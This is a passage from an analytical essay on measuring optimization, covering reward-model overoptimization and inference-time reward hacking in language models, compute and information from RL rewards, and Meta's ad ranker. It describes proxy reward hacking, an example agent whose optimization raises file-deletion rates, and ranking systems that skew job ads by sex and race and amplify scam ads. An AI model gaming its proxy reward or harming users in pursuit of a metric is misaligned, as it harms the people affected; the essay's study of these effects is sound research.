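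The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, and the gold score returns to its starting value at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

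Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using runs of up to 1,000 draws, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. But the curve must eventually fail if gold scores are roughly normal under the base policy. Once the second term dominates, the predicted loss grows in proportion to the KL divergence, while the limit on losses grows only with its square root. Gao and colleagues write that the $\beta$ term implies an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization, but the curve can't safely be extended that far.

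Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Policy size made much less difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This finding is often repeated, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that it is based on only two policy sizes.

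The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look very different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55, which is higher than the sponge's score. Most people would presumably choose the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture overoptimization caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

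### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, which seems odd at first. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should arrive at the tilted policy, which needs slightly less KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

Best-of-n stays close to the base policy because it can only return something that policy has just produced, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning can move further because each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Most of their runs had no penalty, so nothing pulled the policy back when its behaviour changed in ways that didn't affect the score.

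A change that doesn't affect the proxy score can still add a lot of KL divergence. Suppose the base policy begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes the policy begin every answer that way. If the reward model ignores the word, the proxy score doesn't change, but the KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 nats. Best-of-n would need about 270 draws to reach the same KL divergence.

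A small KL divergence can also hide an important change. Suppose an agent's base policy deletes a user's files once in a billion tasks, and the optimized policy does so once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than from picking the better of two draws. Deletion is now ten million times more likely, but it adds little to the divergence because it is still rare, and KL divergence weights the change in each action's log probability by how often the optimized policy takes that action.

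Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms and for these reasons advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. KL divergence worked well within a single method, where trends were smooth and peaks appeared in consistent places.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

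The proxy score was a better common axis than KL divergence. Plotted against it, the two methods' gold scores looked far more alike. This makes sense because both methods are used to raise the proxy score, while KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect it. The match was still imperfect. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

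### Best-of-n equivalents

A proxy score has meaning only within its own task, so an ad ranker's predicted conversion rate can't be compared directly with a language model's reward. A best-of-n equivalent puts systems on a common scale by converting each one's result on some measure into the number of draws whose best would match it.

The equivalent $n$ for a model can differ greatly depending on the measure. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's average proxy score by 3.24 standard deviations, and scores under the base policy are normally distributed. On proxy score, which measures how well the model does on its objective, it is equivalent to the best of 1,000 samples from the base policy. KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. If training also moved the policy 40 nats from the base, the equivalent $n$ on this measure is about $6 \times 10^{17}$, because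 a divergence of $K$ nats corresponds to an $n$ of roughly $e^{K+1}$.

A third option is the win rate, which is how often the optimized policy's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. The comparison involves $n+1$ draws, $n$ from best-of-n and one from the base policy, and if there are no ties, each is equally likely to score highest. A system that wins 90% of the time is therefore equivalent to best-of-9 by this measure. But large values of $n$ are hard to tell apart by win rate, because without ties best-of-1,000 wins about 99.90% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 99.99%.

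The best-of-n equivalent based on proxy score seems the most defensible measure for comparing different kinds of system, because it ignores changes in the policy that are unrelated to the objective. Its weakness is that a large equivalent always depends on an assumed distribution for the tail of the base policy's scores, since nobody can draw $10^{17}$ samples to check it.

### What later work changes

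True performance has also risen and then fallen in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the training settings allowed the policy to move far from its base, performance often peaked after a quarter of the data.

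Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n form, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a hump-shaped curve than for either formula.

Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to deterioration. The two results need not conflict, because in direct alignment the policy is also its own implicit reward model. A larger policy may therefore benefit from a better proxy, just as larger proxies helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

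Fresh human feedback appears to delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. Because this gain is logarithmic, each extra round would add less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains.

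Methods that select among outputs without further training have received the most theoretical attention. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a family of these methods, including best-of-n, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that, as selection increases, the true reward either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. They call the point where it changes from rising to falling the hacking threshold.

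The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the bottom half of proxy scores and for those between the 98th and 99.5th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.52 for a single draw, 0.14 for the best of ten, 0.47 for the best of a hundred and 0.01 for the best of a thousand, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. That may be common, but someone who finds one turning point can't assume there are no others.

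Khalaf and colleagues also tested real proxies, using 12,600 stored answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward showed the familiar rise and fall as selection increased. Others conflicted with the true reward from the start, so any selection lowered it and the base policy did best.

The amount of selection can also differ between systems that make the same number of draws. In soft best-of-n, a system draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. A temperature setting determines how strongly the scores count, so two systems that both draw 1,000 outputs can apply very different amounts of selection. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that softening the choice in this way reduces overoptimization most when the proxy is poor.

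The most recent follow-up, by Aouad and colleagues, repeated the original design with much newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, or 8 nats of KL divergence. They mainly studied how the highest achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, and the same law fitted both best-of-n and exponential tilting.

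The researchers found that agreement when they tilted by reweighting the stored answers by their scores, without training a policy, and they list tests with trained policies as future work. Reweighting can't produce the incidental changes in behaviour that training does, so Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL divergence to compare methods still applies to the models that developers deploy.

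## What does the compute spent on search measure?

Engineers can measure search compute without choosing a baseline, whereas bits of selection, KL divergence and best-of-n equivalents all require one, and people can disagree about which to use. Engineers count search compute in arithmetic operations and can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Ad rankers, trading systems and language models all use compute, and some AI laws already set compute thresholds.

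A count of operations measures how much computation a search used, but not what the search found. Yudkowsky made this point in *Optimization* (2008), after hearing a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He compared this to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought should count as lines "spent", not "produced". Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used.

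The number of bits gained per unit of compute falls as random sampling continues. Drawing $n$ options takes $n$ times as much compute as drawing one, but each doubling of $n$ adds only about one bit. The best of 1,000 draws works out at about 0.01 bits per draw, and the best of a million at about 0.00002. The method is the same, but it appears 500 times less efficient because it ran for longer. A fairer measure is how many more bits a search gained than random sampling would have gained with the same amount of compute.

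The compute needed for each draw also varies between systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that scoring one ad takes 10^8 operations and one attempt by a language-model agent takes 10^15. Then 10^18 operations are enough to compare ten billion ads, which gives 33 bits, or to run a thousand attempts by the agent, which gives 10 bits.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that if a measure ignores compute, the "best" algorithm will usually be exhaustive search, which tries everything. Someone replying to a similar objection under *How to measure optimisation power* argues that Yudkowsky's measure already includes compute implicitly, since a system that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. That is true when time or memory runs out, but the measure doesn't distinguish between two systems that reach the same result when one does a million times more work.

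### Forty bits with no wider effect

Suppose someone encrypts a test message with one of 2^40 possible keys, about 1.1 trillion, and a program tries the keys one by one until the message becomes readable. A random guess has a 1 in 2^40 chance of being right, so finding the key counts as 40 bits of selection, twice as many as choosing the best of a million options. On average the program tries half the keys, which takes about nine minutes at a billion keys a second.

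The only result is one readable test message. If the same key protected a bank's payment system, finding it could do a great deal of damage, though the compute and the number of bits would be the same.

Compute and bits can also vary independently. If the cipher's designer makes each key a million times slower to test, the average search takes 17 years but still counts as 40 bits. If someone leaks the key, the program needs only one attempt, and the result still counts as 40 bits.

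The example is also harmless because readability is such a good proxy for correct decryption. A wrong key almost never produces readable text from a message of reasonable length, so more searching cannot overoptimize this proxy.

### Search done in advance

A system can search when it makes a decision, or it can search during training and store the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, does both. It improves a neural network by playing against itself, then uses that network to guide a search through possible future moves.

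Reinforcement learning also stores the results of search in a language model's parameters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rollouts, the model's attempts at a problem, as exploring candidate lines of reasoning, and training updates as converting feedback into parameter changes.

A decision that uses little compute can therefore depend on a great deal of earlier optimization. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training with ten million attempts raises its success rate to 90%. Before training, it needed 1,000 attempts per problem on average. Afterwards it usually needs one, so the compute used per decision falls almost a thousandfold with equally good results.

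Dividing training compute among later decisions doesn't solve the problem. If the model makes 10,000 decisions, each is assigned 1,000 training attempts, but if it makes ten billion, each is assigned a thousandth of one attempt. The model chooses the same way in both cases, so the difference in compute per decision comes only from how much the system is used.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

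If training compute and decision-time compute could replace each other at a fixed rate, one could at least convert them into a single figure. Jones (2021) measured such a rate by training AlphaZero agents to play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in compute during play for the same performance, until the agent examined only one position before each move and had no search left to cut.

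Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as its compute allows and the highest number wins. If one player draws $2n$ numbers and the other draws $n$, each of the $3n$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. The toy game is best-of-n sampling, and the similarity suggests that compute adds playing strength in Hex much as extra draws add bits. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

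Rates for language models are much less certain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared reinforcement-learning compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. He used OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition called AIME. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

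Ord concluded that raising the score from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. A later OpenAI chart roughly agrees, with scores rising from 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold. Straight-line arithmetic on these readings gives lower figures for the same 20% to 80% rise, about 4,300 times for the earlier chart and 7,400 for the later one. Ord's underlying rule is that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain.

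Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", because it relies on a few data points from charts whose details outsiders can't check. The rate also depends on the training algorithm. In a study at much smaller scale, one algorithm gained more than twice as much as another from each tenfold increase in compute. A difference that large would be enough to close the gap Ord measured.

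A single rate may not exist. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the gains from reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve and level off at a ceiling that differs between methods.

Training compute and inference compute also depend on each other. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helped the first reasoning models mostly by letting them make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Much of the training's benefit therefore appeared only when the models used the extra inference compute.

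Errors grow when one rate is combined with another. Citing Jones and one other estimate, Ord takes 100 times more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) to be worth about 1,000 times more inference, which by his rule is worth a million times more reinforcement learning. Jones's own rate is 15 times more inference for every 10 times more pretraining, so 100 times more pretraining is worth 225 times more inference. Ord's rule then gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, a twentieth of his figure.

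The compute needed for a given result also falls over time. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens (words or parts of words) in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Researchers often correct for such progress with "effective compute", which counts an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result as a doubling of compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses this unit to consider how far AI could improve once it can automate AI research. The correction makes sense, but someone must judge which results are equally good, so effective compute isn't a simple count of operations.

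### How many bits does a reward supply?

Another way to compare methods is by how much information a system can learn from each unit of compute. Ord makes this comparison in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and then sees the real one, which supplies at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, a model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, before it receives a single bit. Ord estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

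A model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt, and only if it succeeds half the time. If it nearly always fails, another failure supplies almost no information because it was expected. The table compares this with the information the model would get from being shown the correct answer, assuming there is only one.

| Chance of success | Bits from "pass" or "fail" | Bits from seeing the answer |
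|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

A model that starts with no skill therefore learns extremely slowly from rewards, which is a good reason to pretrain it first.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a formal version of the limit for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage, which measures how much better than expected an attempt turned out. The direction depends only on the model and the text it produced, so any information about an unknown reward function must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ values, an attempt supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model is. The article describes this as O(1) bits per episode, meaning that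 the limit does not grow with the length of the attempt.

The researchers tested whether such training needs much storage. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On mathematics problems, its smallest version worked as well as training the full model. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which at one bit per attempt is at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest version had 3 million parameters to store them in. This result fits the argument but doesn't test it closely, because at the 2 bits per parameter that the article cites for neural networks, those parameters could have held nearly 20 times as much.

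By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts that training at 100,000 GPU hours, so each GPU hour supplied at most 53 bits on average.

The limit has exceptions. Ord notes that a reward with intermediate scores could supply more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use many more. Thinking Machines Lab says the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because a system that also learns to predict its surroundings could extract much more information from each attempt.

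Such training probably works, despite supplying so few bits, because those bits are relevant. A pass-or-fail reward is entirely about the task, while most of the information in pretraining concerns the wording of unrelated text. Ord accepts part of this, and gives the exact wording of a hastily written online comment as an example of information with little value. A pretrained model may also need only a small change. If it already uses the right strategy in one attempt out of 16, making it always do so is a change of only 4 bits on that problem. Learning a language from scratch would take vastly more bits, and rewards alone could hardly supply them.

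Experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mostly support this explanation. Models were trained on mathematics for only 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts, and their mathematics scores improved. In one model, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect if training concentrates probability on strategies the model already has. On one programming question, the model's 16 answers used three strategies before training and only one after.

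About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to show that. A strategy that the original model uses in 2% of its answers would be absent from a set of 16 answers 72% of the time.

### Bits learned and bits of selection

The bits a system learns from rewards are information about which behaviour earns reward. Bits of selection measure how rare the system's results are under a baseline. The two counts are sometimes equal, as in the key search, where the program starts with no information about the 40-bit key and learns all of it from failed and successful attempts alone.

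*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a result that leads to the same equality in a more general setting. It considers an environment with $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each, and assumes that all the ways the environment could work are equally likely. Seeing an optimal policy then reveals exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. There are $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state, so picking the optimal one also takes $n \log_2 m$ bits of selection if the baseline chooses a policy at random.

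Both examples begin with complete ignorance, unlike a pretrained model. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) studies a mathematical game in which the best action depends on a hidden parameter, and proves that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information about that parameter. That information can come from any source, so a system that learns very little from rewards can still do well if it learned enough beforehand.

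A model could therefore learn one bit from a reward and use it to apply many more bits of selection. Suppose that a pretrained model, given an encrypted message, is equally likely to guess a key or to write a program that tries all 2^40 keys. One bit of feedback is enough to identify which approach works. If the model then always writes the program and decrypts a thousand messages with different keys, it achieves 40,000 bits of selection. Almost all of those bits come from the programming ability it gained in pretraining and the compute it uses on each search.

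## How much optimization does an ad ranker apply?

An ad ranker has a fraction of a second to choose an ad, so it relies heavily on work done before anyone opens the app. Meta's engineers have described most stages of their system, so a reader can trace a single impression (one showing of one ad to one person) through them.

### From ten million ads to one

When Instagram picks an ad to show someone, it chooses from the ads whose advertisers want to reach that person. Advertisers choose their audience by age, location, interests or a list of customers (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019, *Discrimination through optimization*). They also set a budget and tell the platform whether they want views, clicks or sales.

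Andromeda, the retrieval stage, then shortlists a few thousand of these ads without scoring every one. It groups the ads in a hierarchical index and examines only the branches that look most relevant. Meta reported in 2024 that Andromeda had improved recall, the share of relevant ads that retrieval finds, by 6%. The earlier system was therefore missing some relevant ads, and Andromeda can still miss the best ad in the pool.

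Ranking models score the ads that remain. An offline model has already condensed thousands of the person's past views, clicks and purchases into a stored summary. Meta keeps this summary independent of any particular ad, so that a faster online model can combine it with recent activity and each candidate ad. For the online stage, Meta (2026) reports that its Adaptive Ranking Model, which runs on Instagram, has around a trillion parameters and responds in around 100 milliseconds. Meta compares the model's complexity to the roughly 10 billion operations that leading language models use per token. If scoring each of 3,000 ads took that many operations, one impression would take 30 trillion. The true figure is presumably lower, because the system processes the person's history once per request and shares the result across all the candidates.

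The auction then combines these predictions with the advertisers' bids and the quality scores. According to Ali and colleagues, platforms also avoid showing a person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and they may spread an advertiser's budget over the campaign. The ad shown is therefore not always the one with the highest predicted response.

### The ceiling: 23 bits

If the pool holds 10 million ads and the baseline shows each equally often, picking the best ad applies log₂(10,000,000), or 23.3, bits of optimization. With a shortlist of 3,000, retrieval accounts for 11.7 of these bits and the later stages for 11.6. The exact size of the pool makes little difference, since a pool of 40 million ads would add only two bits.

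How much optimization an ad ranker applies depends on how much selection advertisers have already done. If their audience settings leave only 100,000 ads eligible for a person, the ranker can apply at most 16.6 bits, and the advertisers have done the rest of the selection. Meta's Advantage+ tools now choose audiences for advertisers, which Meta says increases the number of eligible ads. This moves some of the selection from advertisers to the platform, even if people end up seeing the same ads.

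The ranker reaches 23 bits only if it always finds the best ad in the whole pool. If retrieval drops the best ads and the winner is in the top thousandth, the count is 10 bits. Prediction errors also lower the count, and a better model can reduce them, but the maximum stays at 23 bits.

KL divergence also has a maximum of 23 bits under this baseline. It doesn't depend on which ads are better, so a broken ranker that showed everyone the same arbitrary ad would also reach that maximum.

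### What reaches the click: 0.02 bits

Suppose random ads get a click once in 1,000 impressions and the ranker's ads get one once in 100. These rates are invented, but a tenfold increase would transform any advertising business. Each impression has two possible outcomes, a click or no click, and the KL divergence of the new outcomes from the old is

$$0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.020 \text{ bits}$$

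The ranker makes a click ten times as likely as random choice does, so each click contributes 3.3 bits. But 99 impressions in 100 still end without a click, and that outcome is about as likely under random choice.

The 0.02 bits are a lower bound on how much the ranker changed the choice of ads. If people's reactions to any given ad stay the same, the click rate can change only because the mix of ads changed, and the KL divergence between the two mixes is at least as large as the divergence between the two click distributions. For a ranker with these click rates and 10 million equally weighted ads, the KL divergence over ads is therefore between 0.02 and 23 bits.

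The gap is so wide because people ignore most ads, including good ones. Suppose 5% of the ads in the pool have a click rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of about 0.05%, for an average of 0.1%. To reach 1%, the ranker must show only ads from the top 5%. That takes 4.3 bits of selection among ads but shifts the distribution of clicks by only 0.02 bits. Picking a single ad from that top 5% would take many more bits of selection without raising the click rate, because all of those ads have the same rate.

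Other measures give different figures for the same clicks. Yudkowsky's measure assigns 10 bits to a click, because the baseline produces one only once in 1,000 impressions, and 0 bits to an impression without a click. The ranker therefore averages 0.1 bits per impression, and random choice averages 0.01. The ranker's best-of-n equivalent is 10, because showing ten random ads and keeping the best result would produce a click 1% of the time, as the ranker does. The standard formula gives best-of-10 a KL divergence of 2 bits, which is a hundred times too high here because nearly all the draws tie at "no click".

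All of these figures are for one impression. If impressions are independent, their KL divergences add up, so a billion impressions at 0.02 bits each come to 20 million bits. The per-impression figure and the total are equally valid, but a figure for a day of advertising can't be compared with a figure for a single decision.

### Against last year's ranker

An ad ranker's measured optimization is tiny when the baseline is last year's ranker, a more realistic alternative than random choice. Meta says its Adaptive Ranking Model, launched in late 2025, has raised the click-through rate by 5% and conversions by 3% for the users it targeted. Meta's work on modelling sequences of user actions, together with other improvements, raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%.

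Meta's announcement does not give the underlying rates, so the table assumes starting rates of 1% for clicks and 0.1% for conversions. It also assumes that the extra clicks on Facebook came from the same number of impressions. The last column gives the number of impressions needed, on average, for the results to provide enough evidence to tell the new ranker from the old one at odds of 1,000 to 1.

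| Change in response rate | KL divergence, in bits | Impressions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, 0.1% to 1% (the invented example) | 0.020 | 490 |
| Clicks, 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.00056 | 18,000 |
| Clicks, up 5% from 1% | 0.000018 | 560,000 |
| Clicks, up 3.5% from 1% | 0.000009 | 1.1 million |
| Conversions, up 3% from 0.1% | 0.0000006 | 15 million |

A 5% improvement on last year's ranker therefore amounts to about a thousandth of the 0.02 bits, or about a millionth of the 23-bit ceiling. It can still be worth a lot of money to a company with Meta's revenue.

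Small yearly figures can also understate a large cumulative change, because the KL divergences between successive versions don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last. About 47 improvements of 5% would raise the click rate from 0.1% to 1%. The divergences for the individual steps total roughly 0.0003 bits, but the divergence between the first and last rankers is 0.02 bits, more than 60 times as large.

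Even with such a small figure for clicks, a new ranker could replace every ad a person sees, because each new ad might be only slightly more likely to get a click than the one it replaced.

### Selection between impressions

The ranker is the result of at least three slower selection processes, the most obvious of which is training. GEM, Meta's central ads model, learns from ad content and records of how people responded, and Meta (2025) says GEM passes what it learns to the company's other ad models. An impression with a 1% chance of a click supplies at most 0.08 bits of information about what people click on, so a billion such impressions supply at most 80 million bits. The records cover only ads that some version of the system showed, so a model trained on them may learn little about the ads that earlier versions rejected.

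This learning takes far more compute than any single choice. Meta trains GEM on several thousand GPUs, reports using 20–25% of their theoretical capacity, and quadrupled its total training compute in 12 months. Assuming 4,000 GPUs that can each do 2 × 10^15 operations a second, a day's training at 22% of capacity would take about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, as much as ranking five billion impressions at 30 trillion operations each. Meta found that its sequence model's accuracy improves with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement, and it sees no sign of the gains levelling off.

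Retraining is also becoming more frequent. Meta plans to update the Adaptive Ranking Model's parameters in place, which would let it adapt to new behaviour almost immediately. More frequent updates give the system more rounds of selection in the same period, although the number of bits available at each impression stays the same.

Platforms also select among versions of the ranker itself. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a ranking algorithm to different users, and look for versions that keep people coming back. Keeping the best of 1,000 versions applies about 10 bits of selection. Those bits can't simply be added to the 23, because they come from a different list of options. They also may not serve the same proxy, since a platform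 can keep or drop a ranker that predicts clicks based on how often people return.

Advertisers also adapt their ads to what the ranker rewards. In 2024 Meta reported that more than a million advertisers had used its generative AI tools to make more than 15 million ads in a month, or about 15 each. If the system finds the best of an advertiser's 15 versions, it adds 3.9 bits of optimization. Meta estimates that businesses using its image generator get 7% more conversions. Comparing the ranker with a random pick from today's pool of ads misses most of this adaptation.

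### Who sees which ads

Outside researchers can't measure Meta's KL divergence, but they can buy ads and see who receives them. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. In their main comparisons, they ran ads at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content. They usually asked Facebook to optimize for link clicks.

The ads reached very different audiences. The audience for five lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Because the job ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, competition alone could not explain the differences between their audiences.

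An audience that is 90% male has a KL divergence of 0.53 bits from a baseline of half men and half women, about 26 times the 0.02 bits in the invented click example. The comparison is loose, because the first figure describes who saw an ad and the second describes what people did when they saw one. Still, a ranker can shift something its owner never asked it to change, such as the gender mix of an audience, much more than it shifts clicks.

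Another experiment tested whether the skew came from users' reactions or from Facebook's own predictions. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image. When the ads targeted lists of several hundred thousand users, the audience was 43% male for masculine images and 39% male for feminine ones. When they targeted all US users, the figures were 58% and 44%. Ali and colleagues had expected a larger audience to amplify the skew by giving the system more people to choose from. The gap widened from 4 to 14 percentage points, which fits that explanation. This is one of the few results in this literature that show a larger side effect when the system has more people to choose from.

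Some of the skew has causes other than predicted relevance. When the researchers ran the same ad with different daily budgets, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. Women seem to have been more expensive to reach, so the campaigns with the smallest budgets lost more of the auctions for them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which studies a live campaign advertising resources to small-business owners, lists differences in baseline engagement between groups as another cause.

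It is also debatable whether these results show a proxy failing. An ad for the best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this could be relevance prediction working as intended. The same mechanism may well have earned the job ads more clicks. Their delivery conflicts with a different aim, that people should hear about jobs regardless of sex or race, which click prediction does not represent.

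The researchers couldn't measure race directly because Facebook doesn't report it, so they inferred it from location, using audiences they had built from North Carolina voter records. They also caution that their results describe their own ads and not job ads in general.

Later work found similar patterns. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed job ads in the UK and found that 96% of the people shown the ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those shown the ad for nursery nurses were women. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) found racial discrimination in how Meta delivered ads for real schools.

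The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes in job ads and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog called the system indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

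A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department led Meta to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the delivery of housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person. The researchers' own method lowered costs and reached more people in every group. At least some of these differences therefore seem fixable without giving up the ranker's benefits.

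### Scam ads

Clicks are an especially poor measure of what people want when the ad is a scam. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported on internal Meta documents for Reuters, in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud.

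Personalization makes the problem worse for the people most at risk. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest, as a click predictor with no other information should.

Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charges likely scammers more to win an auction, a practice referred to in the documents as "penalty bids". A penalty reduces the number of scam ads but doesn't remove the incentive to make them persuasive. If the auction multiplies bids by predicted response, and a penalty halves the weight of a suspect's bid, a scam ad that people are three times as likely to click would still beat an honest ad with the same bid.

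Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view" and called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He said that penalty bids reduced scam reports in tests and also slightly reduced ad revenue.

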